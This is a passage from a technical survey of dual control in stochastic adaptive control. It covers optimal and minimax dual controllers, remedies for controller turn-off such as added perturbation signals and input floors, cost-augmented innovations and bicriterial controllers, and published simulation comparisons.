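Åström's bibliography lists two early works on such small problems, Florentin's *Optimal Probing, Adaptive Control of a Simple Bayesian System* (1962) and Bohlin's *Optimal Dual Control of a Simple Process with Unknown Gain* (1969), a report for IBM's Nordic Laboratory. Åström and Wittenmark added their own solutions in 1971. According to Åström, the optimal laws differed significantly from cautious and certainty equivalence control when the gain could change sign. In simulations, the dual controller avoided both turn-off and the very large inputs of certainty equivalence. The optimal controller operates under the same uncertainty as the cautious one but does not turn off, which is the best evidence from this period that turn-off comes from optimizing only one step ahead.

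An analytical solution requires a specially constructed plant. Sternby (1976), in *A simple dual control problem with an analytical solution*, used a Markov chain, which jumps at random among a fixed set of states. His chain had four states, and the control variable changed the jump probabilities. He derived the optimal dual law, then calculated its performance and that of several suboptimal laws. Such a problem gives an exact check on approximations, but results from four states are a poor guide to the size of the benefit on an industrial plant.

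*Dual control of a first-order system with two possible gains* (Bernhardsson, 1989) shows the effect of the plant's own stability more clearly. The plant is y(t+1) = a y(t) + b u(t) + σ e(t+1), where a is known and b has one of two known values. The belief is then a single number, the probability of the first value, so the hyperstate has only two dimensions. Bernhardsson solved the Bellman equation numerically for different values of a. For small a the controller did not probe, and the region of hyperstates in which it probed grew as the plant became more unstable.

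In the limiting case a = 0, the next output is b u plus noise, so zero input is best for either gain and knowing b has no value. As a increases, each disturbance lasts longer, and on an unstable plant it grows unless the controller corrects it. Knowing the gain therefore becomes more valuable, while a given probe still adds the same amount to the expected loss at the next step.

Rantzer reports in *Dual Control* that, in the numerical solutions of Bernhardsson and of Åström and Helmersson, the optimal controller increases its activity when the uncertainty about b is large. He also describes a version in which the gain drifts and a change in its sign triggers exploration.

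For the drifting gain, Cervin replaced the table with a function fitted to data. His method, neuro-dynamic programming, alternates between estimating the future cost of the current control law and using that estimate to improve the law. He represented the cost with a radial basis function network, which adds up bell-shaped functions centred at different hyperstates. The resulting controller performed much better than both the cautious and the certainty-equivalence controllers. Cervin called it a good suboptimal controller. His result shows that much of the benefit of dual control is achievable, but it doesn't show how far this controller was from the optimum.

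*Approximate Dynamic Programming Strategy for Dual Adaptive Control* applies a related idea to an integrator with unknown gain. It simulates the plant under several control laws, records the hyperstates that occur, and solves the Bellman equation only at those points. This saves much computation because most cells of a full grid describe situations that never arise. A penalty keeps the cost estimates reliable between and beyond the recorded points. But the result depends on the control laws simulated. If none of them probes, the data may contain few of the hyperstates with low gain uncertainty that a probing controller would reach, leaving little basis for estimating their cost.

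### Planning for the worst case

All these solutions minimise the average cost over a probability distribution of the gain and the disturbances. A second approach, minimax dual control, assumes no probabilities and treats the unknown parameters and disturbances as the moves of an opponent trying to maximise the cost. Rantzer justifies the change by the computational burden of the stochastic problem and its poor robustness when the assumed structure of the plant is wrong.

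His example is x(k+1) = 1.5x(k) + b u(k) + w(k), where b is either 1 or −1. The opponent chooses b and every disturbance w to maximise the sum of x² + u² − γ²w², in which the last term penalises large disturbances. If the controller keeps this maximum finite, the total of x² + u² cannot exceed γ² times the total of w², apart from a term for the initial state, so a smaller γ gives a stronger guarantee.

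The controller infers the sign of b from S, the running sum of u(k)[x(k+1) − 1.5x(k)]. Each term equals b u² + u w, so a positive sum suggests that b = 1. For γ = 6.72, the optimal law is certainty equivalence, which applies −0.63x when S is positive and +0.63x otherwise. For γ = 5.8, the optimal law is the same when the evidence is strong, but when |S| is smaller than x² it raises the factor from 0.63 to 1.3. The control is then about twice as strong when the sign of b is uncertain, which is the opposite of caution. Whether the optimal controller explores can therefore depend on how strong a guarantee is required, even for the same plant.

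Kjellqvist (2024), in *Minimax dual control with finite-dimensional information state*, considers an integrator with known gain, where the controller measures only the magnitude of the state, y = |x|. Pointing an antenna poses this problem if the signal weakens equally on both sides of the best direction. The controller keeps a score for each possible sign of the state, based on the smallest disturbances that could explain the data if the state had that sign. It applies −0.7y or +0.7y, depending on which sign has the better score.

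Suppose y = 1 and no disturbance arrives. The next magnitude is 0.3 if the controller has the sign right and 1.7 if it has the sign wrong, so the next measurement identifies the sign. Good control soon makes the sign uncertain again, because it brings the state close to zero, where a small disturbance can carry it across unnoticed. The controller therefore repeatedly loses and recovers the sign of its feedback gain. It works without a separate probing signal because its input is always a fixed fraction of the measured deviation. Kjellqvist proves that this law, though suboptimal, keeps the total of x² + u² below 16 times the total of w², again apart from an initial term.

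The earlier dimension count does not apply to these problems because the controller compares a finite number of hypotheses and needs only one score for each. Kjellqvist and Rantzer (2024), in *Output Feedback Minimax Adaptive Control*, extend the approach to any finite set of linear plants, including plants with imperfect measurements. They look for functions that satisfy the Bellman equation as an inequality, which is enough to guarantee a bound on the worst-case cost without solving the equation exactly. This smaller calculation requires the designer to list the possible plants in advance.

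### When a probe can never pay

An exact solution in Ho (2026), *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal*, appears to contradict the case for probing. The system is x(k+1) = a x(k) + u(k) + w(k), starting from x = 0, where the constant a lies between −Δ and Δ and each disturbance w(k) lies between −1 and 1. The cost is the largest value |x| ever reaches. Ho proves that the lowest cost a controller can guarantee is 1 + Δ, and that a controller that applies a nonzero input before it has any information cannot achieve this guarantee.

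Take Δ = 2. With no initial input, the opponent can move the state from 0 to 1. The controller learns nothing about a from this, because a multiplied a state of zero. The opponent can then choose a = 2 and another disturbance of 1, and the state reaches 3. If the controller starts with a probe of 0.5, the opponent can move the state to 1.5 and then to 4. In general, a probe of size η raises the worst peak by at least ηΔ, because the unknown a amplifies the probe before the controller can learn anything from it.

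Ho's optimal controller tracks the interval of values of a consistent with the data and applies u = −âx, where â is the interval's midpoint. A transition from state x confines a to a range of width 2/|x|, so larger deviations give tighter bounds. When the opponent forces the state to its highest possible value, 3 in the example, the data determine a exactly, and the controller can hold the state within 1 from then on. A controller that explores first and then commits to a fixed gain does worse. For Δ ≥ 1, its worst peak is at least 1 + 2Δ, and that peak is unbounded if the probes applied at zero state never exceed the disturbance bound, because the opponent can cancel them.

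This conclusion depends first on the assumed cost function. If the cost sums squared deviations, smaller deviations later can make up for those a probe causes, but they cannot lower a peak that has already occurred. Assuming the worst case does not by itself rule out exploration. *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems* (2025) also assumes the worst disturbances and parameters, but it bounds the accumulated state errors relative to the disturbances. Under its exact solution, the controller tends to learn the parameters early so that it can exploit them later. Ho cites it as a case in which a minimax controller explores, and limits his own claim to problems with a peak cost, a start at rest, an input that acts directly on the whole state, and no penalty on the input.

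The position of the unknown parameter matters as well. In the running example it multiplies the input, but in Ho's plant it multiplies the state, so disturbances supply excitation for free. This difference remains even if the opponent gives way to Gaussian noise of variance 1 and the controller minimises the expected sum of squares. Let a have variance s, and let the controller start from x = 0 with a probe η and then act optimally. The next three expected squared states are

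1 + η², then 1 + s(1 + η²), then 1 + s

The expected square of the third state does not depend on η, because a larger first state increases the expected square of the second and reduces the variance of a by the same factor. Over three steps, the probe therefore raises the expected cost by (1 + s)η² with no offsetting reduction. In the running example with m = 0, by contrast, a probe lowers the expected cost over just two steps. *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems* also treats the input coefficients as unknown, so the cost measure alone does not explain why its result differs from Ho's.

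Ho's controller can also stop learning. Suppose Δ = 2, the true value of a is 1, and one disturbance moves the state to 1/3, with no disturbances after it. The midpoint of the interval is 0, so the controller applies no input and the state stays at 1/3. Each measurement is compatible with every a from −2 to 4, so it rules out nothing in the original interval, and the controller again applies no input. This is harmless if the cost is the peak of |x|. If the cost is the sum of |x|, it grows by 1/3 at every step without end, whereas a controller that knew a would incur a total cost of 1/3.

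## Restoring excitation with added signals and lower limits

To prevent turn-off, a controller has to apply more input than the cautious law prescribes. Engineers have proposed many ways to do this without solving the Bellman equation, and Wittenmark (1995), in *Adaptive Dual Control Methods: An Overview*, surveyed them. Many keep the cautious controller as a starting point and add some form of probing, as Wittenmark (2002), in *Adaptive dual control*, notes. Ritschel (2026), in *Stochastic Adaptive Control (02421) Lecture 6*, sorts the remedies into four groups:

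- constrain the input, or the uncertainty that will remain after the next step
- extend the one-step cost with a term for future uncertainty
- expand the cost in a series and keep the leading terms
- add a perturbation signal to the cautious input.

Constraints and perturbation signals are the cheapest, because they need almost no computation beyond the cautious law itself.

### What a larger input costs

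Moving the input a distance d from the cautious value raises the expected squared next state by (m² + s)d².

In the turn-off example with m = 0.1, s = 1 and x = 1, changing the input from −0.099 to −0.5 adds 0.16 to the expected cost of 1.99 and cuts the variance, before drift, from 1.00 to 0.80. If the gain is constant and two steps remain, the change is worthwhile because the better estimate lowers the expected cost of the second step from 2.97 to 2.64, a reduction about twice as large as the 0.16 added to the first.

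With s = 0.05 and the same state and estimate, the cautious input is −1.67, so a minimum magnitude of 0.5 would change nothing. The minimum would raise the magnitude from 0.099 to 0.5 only closer to the target, at about x = 0.06. This increase adds just 0.01 to the loss, but it lowers the variance by only 0.0006. The added loss per unit of variance removed is about 19 times as large as at s = 1. A remedy that ignores the current variance will therefore often increase the loss to gain information of little use.

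### Adding a perturbation signal

A perturbed controller applies u(k) = u_c(k) + v(k), where u_c is the cautious input and v is the added signal. Jacobs and Patchell (1972), in *Caution and probing in stochastic control*, give some theoretical support for this structure. They examined how reducing uncertainty and exercising control affect the form of the control law in two simple stochastic control problems with known solutions. They concluded that, outside the linear-quadratic class, the law may need separate terms for caution and probing. This doesn't justify adding an arbitrary signal, because the probing in an optimal law depends on the hyperstate, whereas the signals below follow a fixed or random pattern.

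The added signal should have a low ratio of peak to root-mean-square value, because actuators limit its peak while the information it gives about a gain grows with its mean square. The signal must also vary enough to separate the unknown coefficients. A signal has order of excitation n if no fixed weighted sum of n successive values is always zero. A constant signal has order 1, because subtracting its previous value from its current one always gives zero. Estimating n coefficients on successive past inputs generally takes a signal of order n.

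*Stochastic Adaptive Control (02421) Lecture 3* (Ritschel, 2025) compares the common choices on both criteria, with the following results for signals centred on zero.

| Signal | Peak divided by root-mean-square value | Order of excitation |
|---|---|---|
| Square wave switching every N steps | 1 | N |
| Single sine wave | 1.41 | 2 |
| Pseudo-random binary sequence from r bits | 1 | 2ʳ − 2 |
| Gaussian white noise, cut off at three standard deviations | about 3 | no upper limit |

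A pseudo-random binary sequence looks random but comes from a simple recursion. With three bits, the controller can start from 1, 1, 1 and compute each new bit as the sum, modulo 2, of the bits two and three places back. This gives 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 and then repeats. The controller applies +A for each 1 and −A for each 0. With ten bits, the sequence runs for 1,023 steps before repeating, which is enough for any model an engineer is likely to fit.

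White noise takes an independent random value at every step. If the actuator limits the peak to 1, truncated Gaussian noise has a mean square of about 0.11, compared with 1 for a binary signal. The Gaussian noise has the advantage of taking many different values. Ritschel warns that binary signals are generally unsuitable for nonlinear plants. For instance, if the response depends on the cosine of the input, +A and −A produce the same response.

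### Frequency, amplitude and timing

The feedback loop changes the signal that the plant receives. Suppose the true gain is 0.5 and the controller has learned it, so that u(k) = −2x(k) + v(k). The next state is 0.5v(k) + e(k), and the next input is

u(k+1) = −2e(k) − v(k) + v(k+1)

If v is constant, its two terms cancel, so the state has a permanent offset of 0.5v and the signal adds no variation to the input. A long pseudo-random sequence of amplitude A adds about 2A² to the mean squared input, and a signal that changes sign at every step adds 4A². All three signals raise the mean squared state by 0.25A², so the fastest one is the best choice here.

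When a plant responds slowly, an input that switches quickly disturbs production very little but gives little information about the slow response. For example, if the plant x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) + b u(k) + e(k) runs without feedback, an input that alternates between +A and −A at every step moves the state by only about 0.53bA in each direction, while a constant input of A eventually moves it by 10bA. Holding each binary value for several steps or filtering white noise puts more power into the low frequencies. An engineer can also optimise the whole spectrum before an experiment.

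To choose the amplitude, the engineer can start from the largest acceptable variance. The table assumes drift of q = 0.02 and an input of size A at every step.

| Amplitude A | Variance at which the gain estimate settles | Added to the expected squared next state if b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 1.00 |

Doubling the amplitude of the added signal roughly halves the variance of the gain estimate but quadruples the control loss the signal causes. If the gain is about 0.5 and the standard deviation of its estimate should not exceed that value, the variance must be at most 0.25, which requires an amplitude of about 0.59.

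The signal can run all the time or only when the variance s is high. Suppose the controller switches on a signal of amplitude 1 when s reaches 0.5 and switches it off when s falls below 0.2. If there is no other input, the signal runs for 5 steps out of every 21. Its average power is about the same as that of a continuous signal of amplitude 0.5, but the average of s is slightly higher, 0.34 instead of 0.29. Intermittent probing is therefore not more efficient in itself, but it avoids adding a signal when ordinary regulation already supplies excitation. For example, a controller with a correct estimate of 0.5, correcting disturbances of variance 1, holds s near 0.1, so the signal never switches on.

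The thresholds have to suit the signal's amplitude. With an amplitude of 0.5, the variance settles at 0.29, above the switch-off level of 0.2, so a signal meant to be temporary could never switch off.

A constant gain allows a third schedule, in which the signal fades. The 2024 paper *Regret Minimization in Scalar, Static, Non-linear Optimization Problems* describes how Lai and Wei, in the mid-1980s, combined the loss from deliberate excitation and the resulting control performance in a single measure called regret, the difference between actual and best achievable performance. A permanent signal adds to regret at every step. With b = 0.5 and an amplitude of 1, it directly adds 2,500 over 10,000 steps. If the squared amplitude instead falls as 1/√k, the signal adds only about 50, and it alone still reduces the variance from 1 to 0.005. This schedule would fail if the gain drifted, because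 old data would go out of date while the signal kept weakening.

### A minimum input

An input floor leaves the cautious controller alone until its input becomes too small. Ritschel gives the rule for a minimum size L:

- if |u_c| is at least L, apply u_c
- otherwise, apply an input of size L with the same sign as u_c.

The sign rule holds because inputs of −0.5 and +0.5 provide the same information about the gain, but the negative input has a lower expected cost at x = 1, m = 0.1 and s = 1 (2.15, compared with 2.35). A random added signal does not follow this rule and will sometimes cancel the cautious input, leaving the controller with less information than if it had added nothing.

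The estimated sign of the gain may be wrong. If the true gain is −0.5, an input of −0.5 pushes the state 0.25 further from the target. The resulting measurement also moves the gain estimate, on average from 0.1 to −0.02, so the controller soon tends to reverse the input's sign. When u_c = 0, there is no sign to copy, so the controller can choose one at random or alternate.

Ritschel notes that the floor adds perturbation when turn-off happens but does not prevent it. How much this helps depends on L. With q = 0.02, a floor of 0.5 keeps the variance from settling above 0.29, while a floor of 0.1 allows it to settle at 1.42. At that variance, if the estimate is 0.1, the cautious law applies less than 1% of the certainty-equivalence input.

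Once the gain is known, a floor raises the mean squared state less than a permanent signal of the same size. With b = 0.5 and normal disturbances, the floor of 0.5 acts only when the deviation is below 0.25, which happens on about one step in five. It raises the mean squared state by about 0.4%, compared with 6% for a permanent binary signal of amplitude 0.5.

### A cap on the next variance

Because the next variance does not depend on the next measurement, the controller can also limit it directly. One of the constraints in Ritschel's lectures requires the trace of the inverse covariance matrix, the sum of its diagonal elements, to reach a minimum M. For a single gain, this means

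1/s + u² ≥ M, or |u| ≥ √(M − 1/s)

whenever 1/s is below M. The cap is thus an input floor that disappears once the estimate is good enough. For M = 2 and s = 1, the smallest permitted input is 1, which raises the expected next-step cost in the example by 0.82. The required input never exceeds √M, however large s becomes.

With several parameters, each measurement adds the sum of the squared regressors, which include past outputs, to the trace. A large disturbance can therefore satisfy the constraint without any input from the controller, even though the gain remains unknown.

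Ritschel's alternative applies only to the variance of the gain, and its form depends on how that variance compares with the squared estimate. While s is greater than m², each measurement must reduce the variance to at most a fraction α of its old value. This requires

u² ≥ (1/α − 1)/s

With α = 0.8 and s = 1, the minimum is |u| = 0.5, the same input as in the example. At s = 4 it is 0.25, because a smaller input is enough to reduce a larger variance by a fifth. The term s u² adds 0.25 to the expected cost in both cases, so this contribution is fixed for a given percentage reduction in variance.

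Once s is below m², the next variance must instead be at most γ times the square of the next estimate. Because that estimate is still unknown, the controller can use the present one. With γ = 0.25, the cautious controller applies at least 80% of the certainty-equivalence input. This requirement would be unworkable for an estimate near zero because it would demand almost perfect knowledge in one step.

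The proportional rule works poorly when the true gain is small. If the gain is about 0.1 and q = 0.02, the variance settles at 0.10, still ten times m², so the rule requires an input of about 1.6 at every step indefinitely. This input has little effect on the state but wears the actuator.

### Testing the remedies

Sternby's 1978 report is a small simulation study of one simple scheme for reducing turn-off in the cautious regulator. Simulation results for such schemes need careful interpretation. *Performance Limits in Adaptive Control* (Sternby, 1979) shows that even the optimal system may behave in a way that makes it difficult to test suboptimal laws by simulation. It also shows that with too much parameter uncertainty, there may be no control law that keeps the mean squared output finite.

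A simple case makes both points plausible. Let the plant be x(k+1) = 1.5x(k) + b u(k) + e(k), where b takes a fresh random value at every step, with a known mean of 1 and a variance of 0.8. Probing is useless because past values of b give no information about the next one. Even with the best input, the current state contributes x(k)² to the expected value of x(k+1)², so the disturbances accumulate and the mean square grows without limit. Yet without new disturbances, a deviation would shrink by about 44% per step on a geometric average. Most runs look calm and rare bursts dominate the mean square, so a comparison based on a few runs could easily favour the wrong controller.

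In *A Regulator for Time-Varying Stochastic Systems* (1979), Sternby proposed another suboptimal dual algorithm and used simulations to discuss which systems benefit from it and when simpler schemes are enough. The choice of remedy therefore depends on both the plant and the severity of turn-off.

### Waste, irrelevant directions and saturation

A permanent perturbation keeps disturbing the system after learning is complete. If the gain is constant, the engineer can let the perturbation fade or switch it off. Some excitation must continue if the gain drifts, but regulation may already supply enough.

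An added signal may also improve knowledge that the controller does not need. In the plant with unknown a and b, a signal that is independent of the state separates a from b. If u = −g x already cancels the old state, this separation does not improve the present control, but it may still be worthwhile as protection against bursting.

Saturation means the actuator cannot deliver the requested input. When the input is at its upper limit of 3, an added binary signal of ±0.5 can only lower it, so half of the intended variation is lost. The estimator should use the delivered input, because recording a request of 3.5 when the plant receives 3 would underestimate the gain by about 14% from that data point. According to *Dual Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic*, most proposed solutions leave such limits out of the design, although saturation makes the state distribution non-Gaussian and optimal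 control difficult even with known parameters.

Friction may also stop the valve from responding to small requests. If the estimator treats those requests as delivered, the lack of response moves its gain estimate toward zero and shrinks the estimated uncertainty. A minimum input below the friction threshold therefore makes the gain estimate worse.

### Blind signals and aimed ones

These signals have a fixed amplitude, regardless of how long the controller will be able to use what it learns. With two steps left, a constant gain and s = 1, an input floor of 0.5 lowers the expected total cost at x = 1 and m = 0.1 from 4.96 to about 4.80, close to the optimum of 4.79. At x = 0 and m = 0, the same floor raises the cost from 3.00 to 3.04 because it probes harder than the optimal law. At x = 2 and m = 0.5, the floor has no effect, although the optimal law would probe.

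Blind signals are attractive because an engineer can implement them in a few lines of code and calculate their worst effects in advance. If the gain is known to lie between −1 and 1, a binary signal of amplitude 0.5 can move the next state by at most 0.5. When a floor L acts, it raises the expected next-step cost by at most (m² + s)L². A controller that searches a cost function with several local minima does not automatically provide a comparable guarantee.

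An exploration signal can also be directed with little computation. In *Dual Control Revisited*, Rantzer adds an exploration term to a certainty-equivalence controller for plants with several inputs. The controller calculates how much past inputs varied independently of the state and explores in the direction where they varied least. If two valves have always moved together, for example, it moves them in opposite directions. The sign of the exploration term is set by the difference between the input certainty equivalence now gives and the input predicted from past behaviour, so exploration reinforces a change already under way. The term's size is proportional to the size of the state, and it disappears when the plant comes to rest at its target.

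Rantzer also proves that stability is guaranteed for unmodelled effects up to a fraction δ/[2√2 β(β² + 1)²] of the state's size. The fraction is proportional to δ, which measures excitation on a scale from 0 to 1, and a larger β allows plants that are harder to stabilise. For β = 2 and δ = 0.5, the fraction is only about 0.35%. Rantzer calls the bounds conservative and suggests statistical methods to improve them.

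## Adding the value of information to the cost

The engineer fixes the size of a perturbation signal or an input floor in advance, whereas a cost-augmented controller chooses how much to probe at every step. It minimises a one-step cost with two parts, the expected squared next state and a term that rewards lower uncertainty after the step. *Survey of adaptive dual control methods* (Filatov and Unbehauen, 2000) classifies the methods developed since the early 1960s. Cost-augmented controllers are called explicit dual controllers because the designer writes the reward for learning into them. In implicit dual controllers, the probing comes from an approximate solution of the Bellman equation.

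Wittenmark requires the added term to depend on the input the controller is about to choose and to contain information about the quality of the estimates. The current variance s meets only the second condition, so adding it to the cost leaves the best input unchanged. The next variance, s/(1 + s u²), meets both conditions.

### Choosing a measure of uncertainty

Wittenmark (1975), in *An Active Suboptimal Dual Controller for Systems with Stochastic Parameters*, and Wittenmark and Elevitch (1985), in *An Adaptive Control Algorithm with Dual Features*, used the next variance of the gain. With a weight ρ on this variance, the cost in the running example becomes

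J(u) = (x + m u)² + s u² + 1 + ρ s/(1 + s u²)

When the state is on target (x = 0), zero input minimises this cost as long as ρ s² is no larger than m² + s. If ρ s² is larger, the controller probes. With ρ = 4, m = 0.1 and s = 1, it applies an input of about +1 or −1. It stops probing at the target once s falls below about 0.26, without needing a separate rule to switch probing off.

If several parameters are unknown, the gain variance describes only one of them. The determinant of the covariance matrix describes them all, because its square root is proportional to the volume of the region where the parameters probably lie. In 1977, Goodwin and Payne proposed a reward based on the ratio of the old determinant to the new one. Let P be the covariance matrix, and let ψ list the numbers that multiply the unknown parameters, including the input. With noise of variance 1 and no drift, one measurement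 gives

det P/det P_new = 1 + ψᵀPψ

*An innovations approach to dual control* (Milito, Padilla and colleagues, 1982) rewards the variance of the innovation. A measurement is informative if the controller could not have predicted it well, unless the noise alone made it unpredictable. The parameter errors contribute ψᵀPψ to the innovation variance and the noise contributes 1, so the total is again 1 + ψᵀPψ. The determinant ratio and the innovation variance therefore lead to the same controller. In the running example, both equal 1 + s u².

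This expression is convenient because it is quadratic in u, like the control cost, but it overstates the value of large inputs. With s = 1, an input of 10 reduces the gain variance to 0.0099, and an input of 20 reduces it to 0.0025. Doubling the input removes only another 0.0074 of variance but raises the reward from 101 to 401.

### The innovations controller

Let w be the weight on the innovation variance. The controller minimises

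J(u) = (x + m u)² + s u² + 1 − w(s u² + 1)

The terms in s combine to (1 − w)s u², and setting the derivative to zero gives

u = −m x/(m² + (1 − w)s)

This is the cautious law with (1 − w)s in place of s. A weight of 0.9 makes the controller act as if the gain variance were a tenth of its real value. A weight of 0 gives the cautious law, and a weight of 1 gives certainty equivalence.

The table shows the turn-off example for four weights, with m = 0.1, s = 1 and x = 1. The last column assumes a constant gain and the best possible second input.

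| Weight w | Input | Gain variance after the step | Expected squared next state | Expected cost over two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.099 | 0.99 | 1.99 | 4.96 |
| 0.5 | −0.196 | 0.96 | 2.00 | 4.92 |
| 0.9 | −0.909 | 0.55 | 2.65 | 5.03 |
| 1 | −10 | 0.01 | 101 | 103 |

Changing the weight has almost no effect on the input over half its range, but raising it through the last tenth multiplies the input by 11. With two steps left, the optimal first input is −0.52, which has a cost of 4.79 and corresponds to a weight of about 0.82. At a weight of 0.9, the controller does worse over two steps than a cautious one, although a longer horizon could justify the larger input.

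Weights above 1 produce a larger input than certainty equivalence until the denominator reaches zero at w = 1 + m²/s, which is 1.01 in the example. At or above this weight, the cost has no minimum because the reward for a larger input grows at least as fast as the control loss.

For w = 1.02 the formula still gives an input, +10, but this input maximises the cost. If the actuator allows only inputs between −3 and 3, clipping the result to +3 gives the highest cost in that range, while −3 gives the lowest. A program that allows such weights therefore has to evaluate the cost at both limits.

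Published weights do not all use the same scale. In the cost function Ritschel gives, the weight multiplies the determinant ratio, as w does here. In his control law, the weight is one lower than w, so −1 gives the cautious controller and 0 gives certainty equivalence. He describes only values above 0 (w above 1) as active learning.

That narrow use of the term has some justification. For weights below 1, the innovations controller is less cautious, but it still acts only to regulate the state. Its input is proportional to x, so it is zero when the state is on target. The input is also zero when m = 0, however large the deviation.

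A small gain estimate can therefore still collapse. Repeating the earlier linearisation for the innovations controller gives

m(k+1) ≈ [1 − x(k) e(k)/(1 − w)] m(k)

The estimate typically shrinks while |x| is below about 1.56(1 − w). This limit is 1.56 for the cautious controller (w = 0) and 0.16 for w = 0.9. The reward makes turn-off much less likely on a plant with ordinary disturbances, but turn-off can still occur.

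The same weakness appears when the data determine a combination of parameters but not each parameter. In the earlier plant with unknown a and b, data collected under the fixed feedback u = −g x have established only that a = g b. The innovation variance is s(u + g x)² + 1, and the predicted next state is m(u + g x), so both parts of the cost depend only on how far u is from −g x. For any weight below 1, the controller keeps u = −g x and never identifies a and b individually.

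### The bicriterial controller

Filatov, Unbehauen and Keuchel used two separate cost functions in the 1990s. Their bicriterial controller first finds the cautious input u_c by minimising the expected control cost. It then searches an interval around u_c for the input that gives the least predictable measurement:

1. Compute the half-width δ = η tr P, where η is a design parameter and tr P is the sum of the parameter variances.
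2. Consider all inputs from u_c − δ to u_c + δ.
3. Apply the input in this interval with the largest innovation variance.

In the running example, tr P is s and the innovation variance is s u² + 1. This is a parabola that opens upwards, so its maximum over the interval lies at one of the ends. The difference between the values at the upper and lower ends is

s(u_c + δ)² − s(u_c − δ)² = 4s u_c δ

The controller therefore moves in the direction that u_c already has:

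u = u_c + η s sign(u_c)

In the turn-off example, a half-width of 0.5s moves the input from −0.099 to −0.599. The expected squared next state rises from 1.99 to 2.24, and the gain variance falls to 0.74 before drift. Over two steps, the expected cost is 4.81, close to the optimum of 4.79.

If u_c is exactly zero, both ends are equally informative and the controller can choose either. Many programming languages return zero for the sign of zero, which would leave the controller switched off, so the programmer has to define that sign as +1 or −1. The probe then prevents indefinite turn-off. For q = 0.02 and η = 0.5, the variance cannot settle above about 0.54, even if the cautious input stays at zero.

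With several unknown parameters, the direction also depends on c, the covariance between the errors in b and in the rest of the prediction. The law becomes

u = u_c + δ sign(c + s u_c)

Suppose s = 1, c = 0.3, u_c = −0.1 and δ = 0.5. The variable part of the innovation variance, s u² + 2c u, is 0 at u = −0.6 and 0.4 at u = +0.4, so the controller chooses +0.4, which has the opposite sign to the cautious input. A rule that enlarged the cautious input would give −0.6, and the measurement would be as predictable as with zero input.

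Flídr and Šimandl (2005) derive the law for state-space models in *Bicriterial Dual Control with Multiple Linearization*. They show that the probe always has the same sign as the cautious input if the coefficients of the input are the only unknowns. If all the coefficients are known, the probe disappears because the input cannot reduce any uncertainty.

The bicriterial controller can also leave a feedback law that prevents the parameters from being estimated separately. In the example with a = g b, the cautious input is −g x and both ends of the interval are equally informative. The controller moves to one of them and can begin to distinguish a from b. It moves because tr P is large, whether or not distinguishing the parameters will improve control.

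Šimandl, Král and Hering (2005), in *Neural Network Based Bicriterial Dual Control of Nonlinear Systems*, point out that the computation is comparable to that of cautious control. Their final formula has η in place of δ, the half-width of the interval in their derivation. Filatov and Unbehauen built dual versions of pole-placement, model-reference and predictive controllers in the same way. The probing part is added to the existing controller, so the engineer does not have to redesign the rest.

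### Comparisons in simulation

Šimandl and colleagues compared four controllers on nonlinear plants. Each controller used two small neural networks, one for the gain and the other for the part of the response that does not depend on the current input. The networks' weights were the unknown parameters. In the first test, the output had to follow a smoothed square wave for 200 steps. In the second, which lasted 2,000 steps, the plant switched between three sets of dynamics with gains of 5, 1 and 3.

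They also compared two estimators. An extended Kalman filter represents the belief about the parameters as a single Gaussian distribution. A Gaussian sum filter combines several, which helps when the plant may have switched. The table gives the average sum of squared errors over 100 trials.

| Controller | First test, Kalman filter | First test, Gaussian sum | Second test, Kalman filter | Second test, Gaussian sum |
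|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | 454 | 441 | 23,000 | 1,400 |
| Cautious | 15.8 | 12.8 | 75,000 | 544 |
| Innovations | 10.2 | 8.0 | 17,000 | 89 |
| Bicriterial | 8.7 | 7.9 | 14,000 | 71 |

The controllers that reward information had the lowest averages in all four columns. The bicriterial controller's advantage over the innovations controller is less certain. In the second test with the Gaussian sum filter, their averages differ by 19, while the standard error of the innovations average is about 22. The bicriterial controller's results varied less between trials, however. In the first test with the Kalman filter, their variance was 45, compared with 204 for the innovations controller.

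The cautious controller's average of 544 is also misleading. Its variance across the 100 trials was 2.3 × 10⁷. Each trial's cost is a sum of squares and cannot be negative, so a variance this large means that a single trial contributed more than 85% of the total. The other 99 trials must have averaged about 75 or less, much the same as the bicriterial controller's average. Probing seems to have prevented a rare disaster and to have had little effect on a typical run. Sternby had warned that systems with varying parameters can make simulation tests difficult in this way.

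The choice of estimator mattered more than the choice between the two dual controllers. In the second test, the Gaussian sum filter reduced the bicriterial controller's average from 14,000 to 71. Rewarding information helps little if the estimator computes the uncertainty incorrectly.

Flídr and Šimandl modified the controller to make fuller use of the Gaussian sum. The modified version computes a separate bicriterial input for each Gaussian and averages the inputs, weighted by the Gaussians' probabilities. Over 5,000 simulations, the average root-mean-square error fell from 4.8174 to 4.8146 on one plant and from 3.8841 to 3.8829 on another, which hardly justified the extra calculation. They describe both the original and modified controllers as substantially better than cautious control, but their table includes no results for a cautious controller.

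Input limits can hide the differences between controllers. Królikowski and Horla (2007), in *Dual Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Amplitude-Constrained Systems*, simulated the plant

y(t+1) = 1.8y(t) − 0.9y(t−1) + u(t) + 0.5u(t−1) + noise

for 1,000 steps. The target switched between 3 and −3, the initial estimates were half the true values, and each parameter had an initial variance of 10. They varied the input limit from 0.2, the smallest value that allows the output to reach its target, up to 2. The innovations, bicriterial and certainty-equivalence controllers performed similarly, and the differences narrowed further as the limit approached 0.2. A two-stage controller, which minimises the expected cost of the next two steps, was the exception. Its performance could get worse when the limit was relaxed.

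These results are weak evidence on whether a reward for information prevents turn-off, because the comparison did not include a cautious controller. The innovations controller also had a weight of 0.98, which makes it resemble certainty equivalence. With an initial gain estimate of 0.5 and a variance of 10, a cautious controller would apply only about 2% of the certainty-equivalence input. The innovations controller would apply 56%, and this share rises as the estimate improves. The large target changes also provided excitation.

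Lindoff, Holst and Wittenmark (1999), in *Analysis of Approximations to Dual Control*, compared several suboptimal controllers, concentrating on the Adaptive Predictive Controller and the Active Suboptimal Dual Controller, a name that also appears in the title of Wittenmark's 1975 paper. They reformulated the dual control problem to show the approximation behind each controller, analysed relatively simple examples, and then simulated more complicated time-varying plants. They concluded that a successful approximation must account for how the parameters will develop. This favours controllers that account for future parameter changes over those that only increase the input.

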